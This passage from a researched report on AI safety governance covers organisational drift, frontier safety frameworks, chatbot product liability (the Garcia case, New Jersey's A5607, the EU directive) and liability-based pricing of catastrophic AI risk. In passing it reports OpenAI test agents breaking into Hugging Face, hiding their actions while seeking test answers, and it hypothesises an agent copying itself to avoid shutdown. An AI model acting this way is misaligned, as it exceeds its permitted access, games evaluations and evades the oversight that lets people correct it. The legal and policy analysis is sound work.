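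The criteria come from other industries, so a low score shows that a framework falls short of those industries' practice but does not measure how likely a disaster is. The study suggests that higher scores could make AI substantially safer, which assumes that better frameworks reduce risk. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on frontier AI.

### How careful organisations drift

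Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Barkett and colleagues suggest how this could happen in a company full of conscientious people, using a theory from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger.

Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the organisation became more confident that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals might fail in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and people who wanted to delay a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.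 Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of risk the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a departure from safety norms as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Barkett and colleagues identify four causes: pressure to deliver, false reassurance from past success, divisions within an organisation that stop information from reaching decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence. They argue that all four exist at frontier developers, citing safety researchers who resigned in protest and companies that write, apply and enforce their own rules. They admit that this evidence is also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions, and that AI companies discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

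They propose that researchers distinguish drift from learning by comparing changes across successive versions of the companies' safety policies with outside events. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. The weakened commitments that Stelling and colleagues found would be useful data for this test, but many companies do not publish the reasons for their revisions.

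This diagnosis differs from the senators' charge that AI developers are reckless. If disasters can happen even when competent people follow procedure, punishing individuals will not fix much. Barkett and colleagues instead want safety staff who do not report to managers under pressure to launch, outside investigators modelled on America's National Transportation Safety Board, and a confidential, blame-free system for reporting problems. Removing blame encourages people to report near misses, but it does not compensate anyone harmed by an AI system.

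European regulators have started to specify how companies should divide responsibility for AI risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the section on responsibility for systemic risk in the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. Under the code, a company must decide who oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is adequate. It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. The report shows how these requirements reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into priorities and a detailed checklist.

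In the scoring study, most companies' frameworks lacked these arrangements, among others. Clear roles might also have helped OpenAI's staff to connect what they saw in May with what happened in July. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people also need the power to intervene, and being named on an organisation chart does not prove that someone can stop a launch. Kroll and colleagues warn that companies may perform risk management for its own sake, which is a danger with any checklist.

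### A broader idea of AI safety

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that AI safety should continue an old engineering tradition. Aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity all build in redundancy, monitor systems continuously, and update their rules as evidence accumulates. Treating AI as an exception would mean relearning those fields' hard lessons. Kasirzadeh proposes compulsory baseline safeguards wherever AI affects people's safety or rights, a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, expert bodies that audit models and replicate claims about them, and public funding for open-source oversight tools.

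Part of the case is political, because legislators can regulate failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is plausible. People who disagree about the probability of extinction can still agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit. Kasirzadeh also expects measurable standards to reduce "compliance theatre", but the 737 MAX gives less reason for confidence, since its fatal crashes happened after Boeing went through an elaborate certification process.

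The empirical support comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers. They searched two academic databases for work on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, and screened nearly 2,800 results. They sorted the remaining papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a familiar problem in reliability engineering. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical remedies, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction.

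The review shows that a large body of practical safety research exists, but it is weaker evidence about the field as a whole. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and largely excluded research that had not been peer reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it also excluded the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. These exclusions partly explain the low count for extinction.

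Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligence by pointing out that safety engineering has always been incremental. Simple inspections of early aircraft grew into strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures. This argument is persuasive for failures that people can survive and investigate. But Stelling and colleagues note that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would remove the feedback that made other industries safer. A proponent of the superintelligence account could accept all of Kasirzadeh's proposals and still think they would not prevent the worst case.

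In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering because this would exclude Bostrom's theoretical arguments about what intelligent machines might want, as well as proposals to license powerful models. They add that harms from autonomous agents have no equivalent in traditional safety engineering. They would rather define the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Their objection applies to people who would count work as AI safety only if it uses engineering methods. It applies much less to Kasirzadeh, who wants a field with many approaches and accepts existential risk as a legitimate subject.

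### The word "accident"

Some people who fear a catastrophe from misaligned AI have considered borrowing terms from industrial safety. A forum post, *Proposal*, suggests calling this danger an "accident risk", in the same sense as an accident with heavy machinery. The post argues that the term immediately corrects newcomers, who often assume that AI catastrophe means deliberate misuse, and discourages them from attributing human feelings to a machine. It adds that with heavy machinery, nobody accepts a designer's good intentions or an expert's brilliant plan as a substitute for proper risk management.

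One commenter on the post objected that "accident" implies a departure from a safe default path. The commenter thought that with advanced AI, a bad outcome is the default and developers have to find a narrow path to a good one, but still considered the word useful for talking to the public. In Perrow's theory, a normal accident arises from the ordinary working of a system, which answers part of the objection, although Perrow was describing systems that usually work. Another commenter thought war was a better comparison, because the frightening thing about a superintelligence is that it would act against people on purpose.

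The researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that "accident" excuses developers by making an obvious danger sound unpredictable, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. In his view, hardly anyone wants that, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He therefore compared most existential risk from AI to climate change and called it structural, meaning that incentives such as competition produce it. He later clarified that he objected mainly to sorting every risk into one of two categories.

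Several people replied that an accident can be somebody's fault. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah noted that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" makes it sound as if no one in particular did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers only needed to take more care, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

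Safety researchers do consider those incentives. Barkett and colleagues put commercial pressure at the centre of their account of the 737 MAX, and Kroll and colleagues treat incentives as a hazard in their own right. But the word "accident" may still hide incentives from a general audience. One participant in the discussion observed that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody is to blame for a crash. Another participant, Rob Bensinger, was less worried about blame and thought the main problem was that "accident" sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

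## AI systems as defective products

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of using the app. Garcia claimed, among other things, that the app was defective. Her suit was one of the first to test whether chatbots fall under product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products.

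### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss the case. In deciding such a motion, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether they could make the defendants liable. The account below is therefore Garcia's, and no jury has examined it.

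Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He became withdrawn, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, and he exchanged messages with one of the characters until moments before he took his own life.

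Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where the founders had built an earlier chatbot. Google had refused to release that chatbot in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a program's words. Garcia said Google later contributed technology and computing power to Character.AI. The court accepted that this, if true, could make Google liable as a component manufacturer.

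The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. One court had rejected the claim that a video game was a product in a suit by a mother who blamed the game for inspiring a player to stab her son. But a Florida court had accepted that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product in a suit by someone hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted. The claim against Lyft concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

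Garcia objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to how the company had built the app. She complained that the app did not check users' ages, offered no way to report a problem, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human habits such as stuttering. On 21 May 2025 the court held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

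This distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which has nothing to do with what any character says, but harder to apply to a stutter, which is a design choice that users read as text.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. The court agreed that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller defend the rights of young men who could not legally buy from her. But it was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. The court drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company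 leaves a decision to an AI tool.

The case never reached that stage. ABC 17 News reports that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, with good cause, reopen the case. The public got neither a verdict on whether the app was defective nor the published findings that an accident investigation would normally produce.

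Other companies still contest the point. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one, and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The widow of a man who died in the attack says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The Garcia ruling does not bind the judge in her case, because federal trial courts do not have to follow one another.

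### Three kinds of defect

A phone charger can be defective in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a loose wire that was not in the plans. It has a design defect if every charger of that model overheats because the plans left out a cheap cut-off switch. It has a warning defect if it is safe on a table but dangerous under a pillow, and its leaflet contains no warning about this.

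Manufacturing defects are hard to find in a chatbot, because everyone who uses a given version gets the same software. Even when a chatbot gives a rare, bizarre answer, the program that produced it is exactly the one the company meant to release. A complaint that it sometimes produces such answers is therefore a complaint about its design, although a lawyer could argue that they are manufacturing defects, like a loose wire, because the company never intended them.

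Warning claims fit more easily. Garcia said that if she had known about the app's dangers, she would have kept her son off it and looked for other help. The defendants replied that she had not shown she routinely read warnings. The court did not require her to show this in her complaint, although under Florida law a plaintiff who ignored a warning label or already knew of the risk loses this kind of claim.

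Whether an AI system counts as a product or a service matters because it usually decides what a victim has to prove. If a charger burns down a house, the owner must show that the charger was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless, whereas if an electrician's work burns it down, the owner must show that the electrician was careless. The usual reasons for being stricter with manufacturers are that customers cannot inspect a factory, and that a manufacturer can test its goods and spread the cost of injuries across everyone who buys them. Both reasons seem to apply to a company that offers the same chatbot to millions of people.

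American courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is intangible, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) lists the distinction between products and services among the grounds on which defendants have won dismissals.

Strict liability for defective design differs less from negligence than its name suggests. Many American courts find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and much the same evidence would show that the designer was careless. Garcia's negligence claim also survived, so she could have gone to trial even if she had lost the argument that the app was a product. The court held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

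### Testing a chatbot's design

Suppose a 15-year-old spends most nights talking to a character on a companion app that insists it is a real person. After several months she has a breakdown and goes to hospital, and her parents sue. A court that requires proof of a safer alternative design would take the parents through roughly four steps.

1. They must identify something the company designed. They might point out that characters deny being software and that children can use the app all night. It would not be enough to say that the conversations upset her.
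2. They must show that the risk was foreseeable. The company's own research, complaints from other users and published studies would all help.
3. They must propose a reasonable alternative. Characters could admit to being software, and the app could close overnight for anyone under 18.
4. They must show that the design caused the injury, which means that the alternative would probably have prevented it.

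The third step involves comparing costs and benefits. Say that the app has 2 million teenage users, and that each year 1 in 100,000 of them has an emergency like this one, making 20 in total. The alternative design would prevent half of these. If a court values the harm in each case at $3 million, the alternative avoids harm worth $30 million a year, or $15 per teenager. If it costs the company and its users $4 per teenager, including whatever enjoyment the restrictions take away, the existing design is defective. If it costs $20, the existing design passes. (All these figures are invented.)

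A family that wins on the third step can still lose on the fourth, because the plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the defect more probably than not caused the injury. The alternative in this example prevents half of the emergencies, so on the statistics alone there is only a 50 percent chance that it would have helped this girl, just short of the standard. Every family could lose this way, even if the design failed the cost comparison by a wide margin. Her parents would need evidence about her in particular, which her chat logs might supply. The company would probably answer that she had other troubles, or that she would have lied about her age.

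The Supreme Court of Florida, where Garcia sued, held in 2015 that a plaintiff may show that a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, instead of showing that a safer alternative existed. This test may be easier to meet when an app is rated for ages 12 and over, because parents could reasonably expect it to be suitable for a 14-year-old. But people have used companion chatbots for only a few years, so jurors may have no settled idea of how safe one should be.

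### New Jersey's bill

A legislature can declare that chatbots are products. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would do this (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Its sponsors introduced it on 5 October 2026, and a committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. Paul Kanitra, the Republican who abstained, likened the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire (Pizarro, 2026, *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*). In mid-November the bill was waiting in the Assembly's appropriations committee.

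The bill draws on model legislation that three advocacy groups wrote for use anywhere in the country. In *People-First Chatbot Bill*, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) start from the premise that chatbots are "products, not people", which they call a simple truth. They want companies to be held responsible for harmful chatbots just as companies are for chargers that start fires or airbags that fail to open. Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that legislators in seven states had introduced versions of the model bill so far in 2026, besides the one in Congress.

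The model bill goes further than the comparison with a charger suggests. The maker of a charger is liable if the charger was defective. The model bill would make a provider pay for "any injury" that its chatbot causes a user, however careful the provider had been, and the clause doesn't mention a defect. Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to use a ladder, and the user follows the instructions, slips and breaks an arm. An ordinary design claim would fail because nothing was wrong with the chatbot. Under this clause, the user could at least argue that using the chatbot led to the injury. But the next line of the bill declares chatbots to be products in product liability actions, so a court might read the two together and require a defect.

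Legislators may not have noticed the difference between negligence and strict liability. Joe Danielsen, a sponsor of A5607 who chairs the committee that approved it, described the bill as ensuring that providers take care not to cause injury. That is closer to negligence, because taking care is no defence under strict liability.

In other respects the clause is narrower than ordinary product law. It covers only injuries to users, so it would not cover the people shot at Florida State University, who were not using ChatGPT. Their families would have to rely on ordinary product liability, which in Florida already extends to bystanders foreseeably injured by a defective product.

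Much of A5607 deals with matters other than defects. It would bar providers from selling chat logs, require monthly checks for risks to users, and let the state's attorney general seek $5,000 for each violation. It would also apply to businesses that merely make a chatbot available, so a shop with an automated assistant on its website might be held responsible for what the assistant does. Giella contrasts A5607 with another New Jersey bill, A5090, which would impose larger penalties on companies that fail to prevent specified harms but would excuse those that had made reasonable efforts.

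### Brake pads and free speech

The industry's main objection is that software differs from the products that product liability was made for. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, argued this in opposing an Illinois bill that uses the liability clause from the same model legislation. It said that a defective brake pad causes harm in a predictable way, stays the same after it leaves the factory, and allows investigators to trace what went wrong. A chatbot, it argued, changes with every update, and an answer that helps one user may harm another. NetChoice concluded that since nobody can predict every failure, strict liability would make companies pay without limit for harms they could not have foreseen. It prefers to rely on negligence and fraud law.

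NetChoice also named medicines among the products whose harms are predictable, which weakens the contrast. A drug that cures one patient can injure another, and courts have long handled such cases through claims about warnings and design. Updates complicate matters. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that a chatbot may be safe at launch and become harmful after taking in new data, and that developers, data suppliers and the businesses that deploy it may all have contributed to the harm. But a court can examine the version running on the day of the injury if the company has kept it. A company that can change its product remotely also has more control over it than a manufacturer has over brake pads it has already sold.

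The objection is much stronger against the model bill's clause than against the Garcia ruling. Under the usual design test, a company is not liable for a risk nobody could have foreseen. The model clause has no such limit, and NetChoice is right that it does not explain what happens when a user ignores warnings. Legislators could fix this by adding the word "defective". NetChoice gives no evidence for its prediction that companies will avoid developing AI applications altogether, and OpenAI has continued to offer ChatGPT despite a growing number of suits.

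Free-speech groups are concerned instead with First Amendment protection for AI output. When Character Technologies asked the court in Florida for permission to appeal immediately, FIRE supported the request. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the court's treatment of the First Amendment cursory and argues that the law must protect AI output just as it protects expression created with any other tool. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also backed an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

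Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) reports that Garcia had argued that predictive text is not speech and that, even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful. Her first argument is more doubtful, because a person who asks a chatbot about a medical condition or a political party has an interest in receiving the reply, whether or not the reply has an intended meaning. A court could recognise that interest and still allow claims over a missing age check, because such claims would not punish anyone for an idea.

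The worry is more serious when the safest design is a chatbot that won't discuss a subject. A company facing liability for any conversation about suicide might program its chatbot to refuse the subject, even when a novelist raises it or a frightened teenager wants to know where to get help. Rules that apply only to minors carry a similar risk. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* agrees with California's governor, who vetoed a bill because it might have stopped children from using AI at all. The design test can count the value of lost conversations as a disadvantage of the alternative design, but the model bill's clause offers no obvious way to consider it.

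### The European directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the EU has settled the question. Directive 2024/2853, which in 2024 replaced the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, expressly makes software a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that go on the market after that date. Victims will sue under that national law, not under the directive itself.

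ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as its manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault, and no contract with the victim can exclude this liability. A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect, and judges must take into account its ability to keep learning after release.

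The directive also makes defects easier to prove, which matters when the evidence is on a company's servers. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the victim presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or malfunctioned obviously. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

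Unless a member state decides otherwise, the directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence addresses NetChoice's complaint about unforeseeable harm more directly than anything in the New Jersey bill. The directive's preamble also says that information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. European judges will therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is information or a software malfunction, which is a version of the problem in Garcia.

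The directive compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. It also does not cover purely financial loss. A person can therefore claim if a defect causes an AI agent to delete their family photographs, but not if it causes the agent to send their savings to a fraudster. American courts generally apply a similar rule, leaving purely financial losses from defective products to contract law. ActuIA notes that on 13 October 2026 the bank JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses themselves.

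### The exploding charger

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have helped victims to sue under national negligence law. In certain cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it to claim for any kind of loss that national law recognises. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

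On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger blows up in someone's home, people call it dangerous junk, not innovation, and hold the manufacturer liable. She wanted the same for AI. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

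The comparison with a charger is a poor argument for reviving the withdrawn proposal, because the new product directive already treats a defective chatbot much like a defective charger. The withdrawn proposal dealt with carelessness, which the owner of an exploding charger does not have to prove.

Van Sparrentak has a better argument when she demands a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and under the product directive a manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market. The directive compensates only natural persons, and Hugging Face is a company. It also excludes data used for professional purposes, which includes Hugging Face's data. Any one of these obstacles would stop a claim. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life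 Institute described critics in the Parliament who think such incidents have exposed a gap that leaves neither the public nor European businesses fully protected.

That gap remains despite Kokalari's reply, because the AI Act lets regulators question and fine companies but gives an injured person no right to damages. The Act may still be the better tool for preventing harm, and a new liability law would add to companies' costs. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report cited by Stanciuc.

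### Who is left to sue

Product liability works best when the victim is identifiable, the maker is known and a safer design was available. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If that is true, it is easy to describe a safer design, such as a chatbot that refuses to plan withdrawal from an anti-seizure drug and refers the patient to a doctor. The superintelligence account largely leaves out such deaths, but under product liability her parents can seek compensation, and a court can judge their claim without deciding whether machines will one day escape human control.

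Many harms have no such plaintiff. If chatbots made a million pupils slightly worse at constructing an argument, no single pupil could prove a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit, and most would never know they had been harmed. Damage to public trust or political debate is even harder to link to a particular victim or product. Apparently for this reason, the model bill does not leave emotional dependence on chatbots to the courts. It would require companies to publish assessments of the risk and switch off features that make it unreasonably high for children, whether or not anyone had sued.

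Legal claims would also be of little use after a very large disaster, because the maker might be unable to pay them or, if everyone had died, because no one could bring them. If a defective AI system killed a million people, for example, the damages could be many times what its maker owned, and most of the bereaved would receive little.

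## Liability as a price on catastrophic risk

Damages compensate victims, but they also give a company that expects to pay them a reason to prevent harm. Economists are most interested in this second effect. The risk that an AI system poses to strangers is an externality, and liability adds it to the developer's costs. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the result as a direct financial incentive to look for dangers and guard against them before releasing a powerful system.

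The law professor Gabriel Weil has applied this argument to disasters on the scale that the superintelligence account predicts. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he compares developers to drivers. Drivers who must pay if they hit a pedestrian have a reason to drive carefully and skip unnecessary trips. Lawsuits would do little about exhaust fumes, because each car harms many people very slightly, so a fuel tax suits that problem better. In a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Weil argues that harms from AI are likely to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and companies. If so, they resemble collisions more than exhaust fumes, and liability would suit them better than a tax.

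### How much care is enough

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Had he been on board, he could have called for help in time. When the case reached a federal appeals court in 1947, Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone there. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

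B < P × L.

Hand concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour it was fair to expect someone on board during working hours. The test is more exact if P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm, since few precautions remove a danger entirely. A court that compares a chatbot with a safer alternative design makes much the same calculation.

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected harm is $20 million. Another month of testing would cost $5 million and halve the chance, which would avoid $10 million of expected harm. The testing is worth more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent and would have to pay for any damage that the testing would have prevented.

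A developer that does the testing has taken reasonable care, but a 1 in 200 chance of a $2 billion loss remains, which is an expected harm of $10 million. Under negligence, the victims bear that harm, so a developer that expects a $6 million profit after paying for the tests will release the agent, even though the expected harm to others exceeds its profit. Strict liability would make the developer count the whole $10 million, so it would wait or cancel the release.

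The main economic case for strict liability is that courts applying negligence law consider how carefully a company did something, and rarely whether it should have done it at all. Hawthorne similarly writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger to third parties.

The calculation leaves out benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Customers might value the agent at $15 million more than they pay for it. Releasing it would then do more good than harm overall, but a strictly liable developer that could not raise its price would still cancel. Liability makes the developer count harm to strangers but gives it no credit for these benefits. This matters more for AI than for blasting at a quarry, because a quarry sells most of what it produces, while a useful discovery made with an AI model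 may help people who never paid the developer.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) makes a more practical argument for strict liability, which is that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. Its model bill, published in July, would make the developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable when those systems cause a catastrophe. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but they would still have to prove that the system caused their loss, and they might need the same records to do that.

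American courts could impose strict liability on advanced AI without a new law, because they already impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, which the law used to call ultrahazardous. These are uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI fits because it poses some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. His main example is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, but the known damage was to data and credentials, which a judge might not consider physical harm. A judge might also say that AI is too widely used to be uncommon, although very few companies train the most capable models.

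### Damages for near misses

Strict liability still fails for disasters so large that no victim could sue or collect. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable", including those from any disaster that stops the courts from working. A developer that expects to pay no more than its assets are worth has little financial reason to distinguish between a very large disaster and an even larger one.

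Weil's solution is to charge for the catastrophe before it happens, using punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose an AI system does some limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. The victim would receive compensation for the actual harm, and the court would add a sum for the risk of the worse outcome. In its simplest form the formula is

extra damages = expected uncompensable harm ÷ probability of a compensable event.

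The expected harm is divided by the probability of a near miss because the developer pays only when one occurs. If that probability is 1 in 100, the developer must pay 100 times the expected harm when a near miss happens, so that its average payment equals the expected harm.

American regulators value a life at about $10 million when assessing safety rules, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, even ignoring future generations. A release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone therefore has an expected harm of $80 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1 percent, each near miss should carry extra damages of $8 trillion, which is more than any developer could pay.

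The bill falls in proportion to the risk. These invented figures all assume the same 1 percent chance of a near miss:

| Chance of extinction from one release | Expected harm | Extra damages for a near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $8 billion |

According to Weil, current insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so an ordinary policy could cover only the damages in the bottom row. A court could collect the full damages from the developer of an extremely safe system, but not from one whose system was a thousand times more dangerous. More frequent near misses would help by lowering the damages. If a near miss had a 50 percent chance of happening, the damages in the top row would fall to $160 billion.

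The formula also needs a rule for which incidents count. Weil would ask how much uninsurable risk the developer created, and how much the measures that would have prevented the harm would also have reduced that risk. A chatbot that libels a politician should lead to little or no extra payment, because preventing libel does little to prevent extinction. An agent that copies itself to outside computers to avoid being shut down should lead to a large extra payment.

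OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would be a harder case. An expert for the victims could point out that hundreds of agents took part and tried to hide what they were doing, and that better monitoring would also guard against something worse. OpenAI's expert would reply that the agents were looking for test answers. Neither expert could calculate the chance of extinction. Weil expects experts to disagree in this way, and wants juries to use the incident as evidence when they estimate the risk that the developer should have recognised when it made its decisions.

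He is not very worried about inaccurate juries, because deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay on average, and random errors would cancel out. The errors cancel out only if developers can pay the high awards as well as the low ones. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, but half of juries award $2 billion and the other half award $18 billion. A company with only $10 billion would pay $6 billion on average, which is too little even though the juries are unbiased.

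Existing law would also get in the way. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would not owe any. The Constitution also limits their size, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. If a near miss did $50 million of harm, this would normally keep the extra damages below $500 million, a tiny fraction of $8 trillion. There is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make such large changes, but even a legislature would face the constitutional limit.

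### When the bill is bigger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court would award. A large enough disaster would make any company judgment-proof, even a large, wealthy one.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose release carries $80 billion of expected harm, is worth $500 billion. A near miss would bankrupt it. With a 1 percent chance of a near miss, its owners' expected loss is $5 billion, one-sixteenth of the expected harm to everyone else. If waiting six months would remove the danger at a cost of $20 billion, waiting would benefit society, but the owners would do better by going ahead.

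Five billion dollars is still a considerable incentive. The company would pay for any precaution that cost less than that and removed the chance of a near miss, and its managers might fear bankruptcy more than the arithmetic justifies. But the incentive stops growing once the damages exceed everything the company owns, so raising them from $8 trillion to $80 trillion would not change its decision.

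Weil wants AI developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world and stood to lose all of it. Punitive damages can provide part of the incentive, and a legislature could provide the rest by requiring developers to buy insurance.

### Insurance and nuclear power

If insurance were compulsory, a developer could not train or release a powerful system until an insurer had agreed to cover it, and the required coverage would rise with the system's capabilities. This would help with developers who believe their systems are safe, since the threat of damages does not deter people who expect no harm. An insurer with its own money at stake might be harder to convince, and could charge more for a poorly tested model or refuse to cover it.

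The insurer's liability is also limited. If it writes a $10 billion policy, it loses $10 billion whether the damage is $11 billion or $8 trillion. Weil estimates that $10 billion would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. In his paper he treated harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable, but he now suggests starting with a low limit and raising it for any company that shows it can buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion. Some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so a new law would probably have to change that too.

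The United States has had a compulsory insurance scheme for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers were then willing to cover only $60 million per plant, and companies would not build reactors while an accident could bankrupt them. The government promised to cover up to $500 million more, and Congress capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

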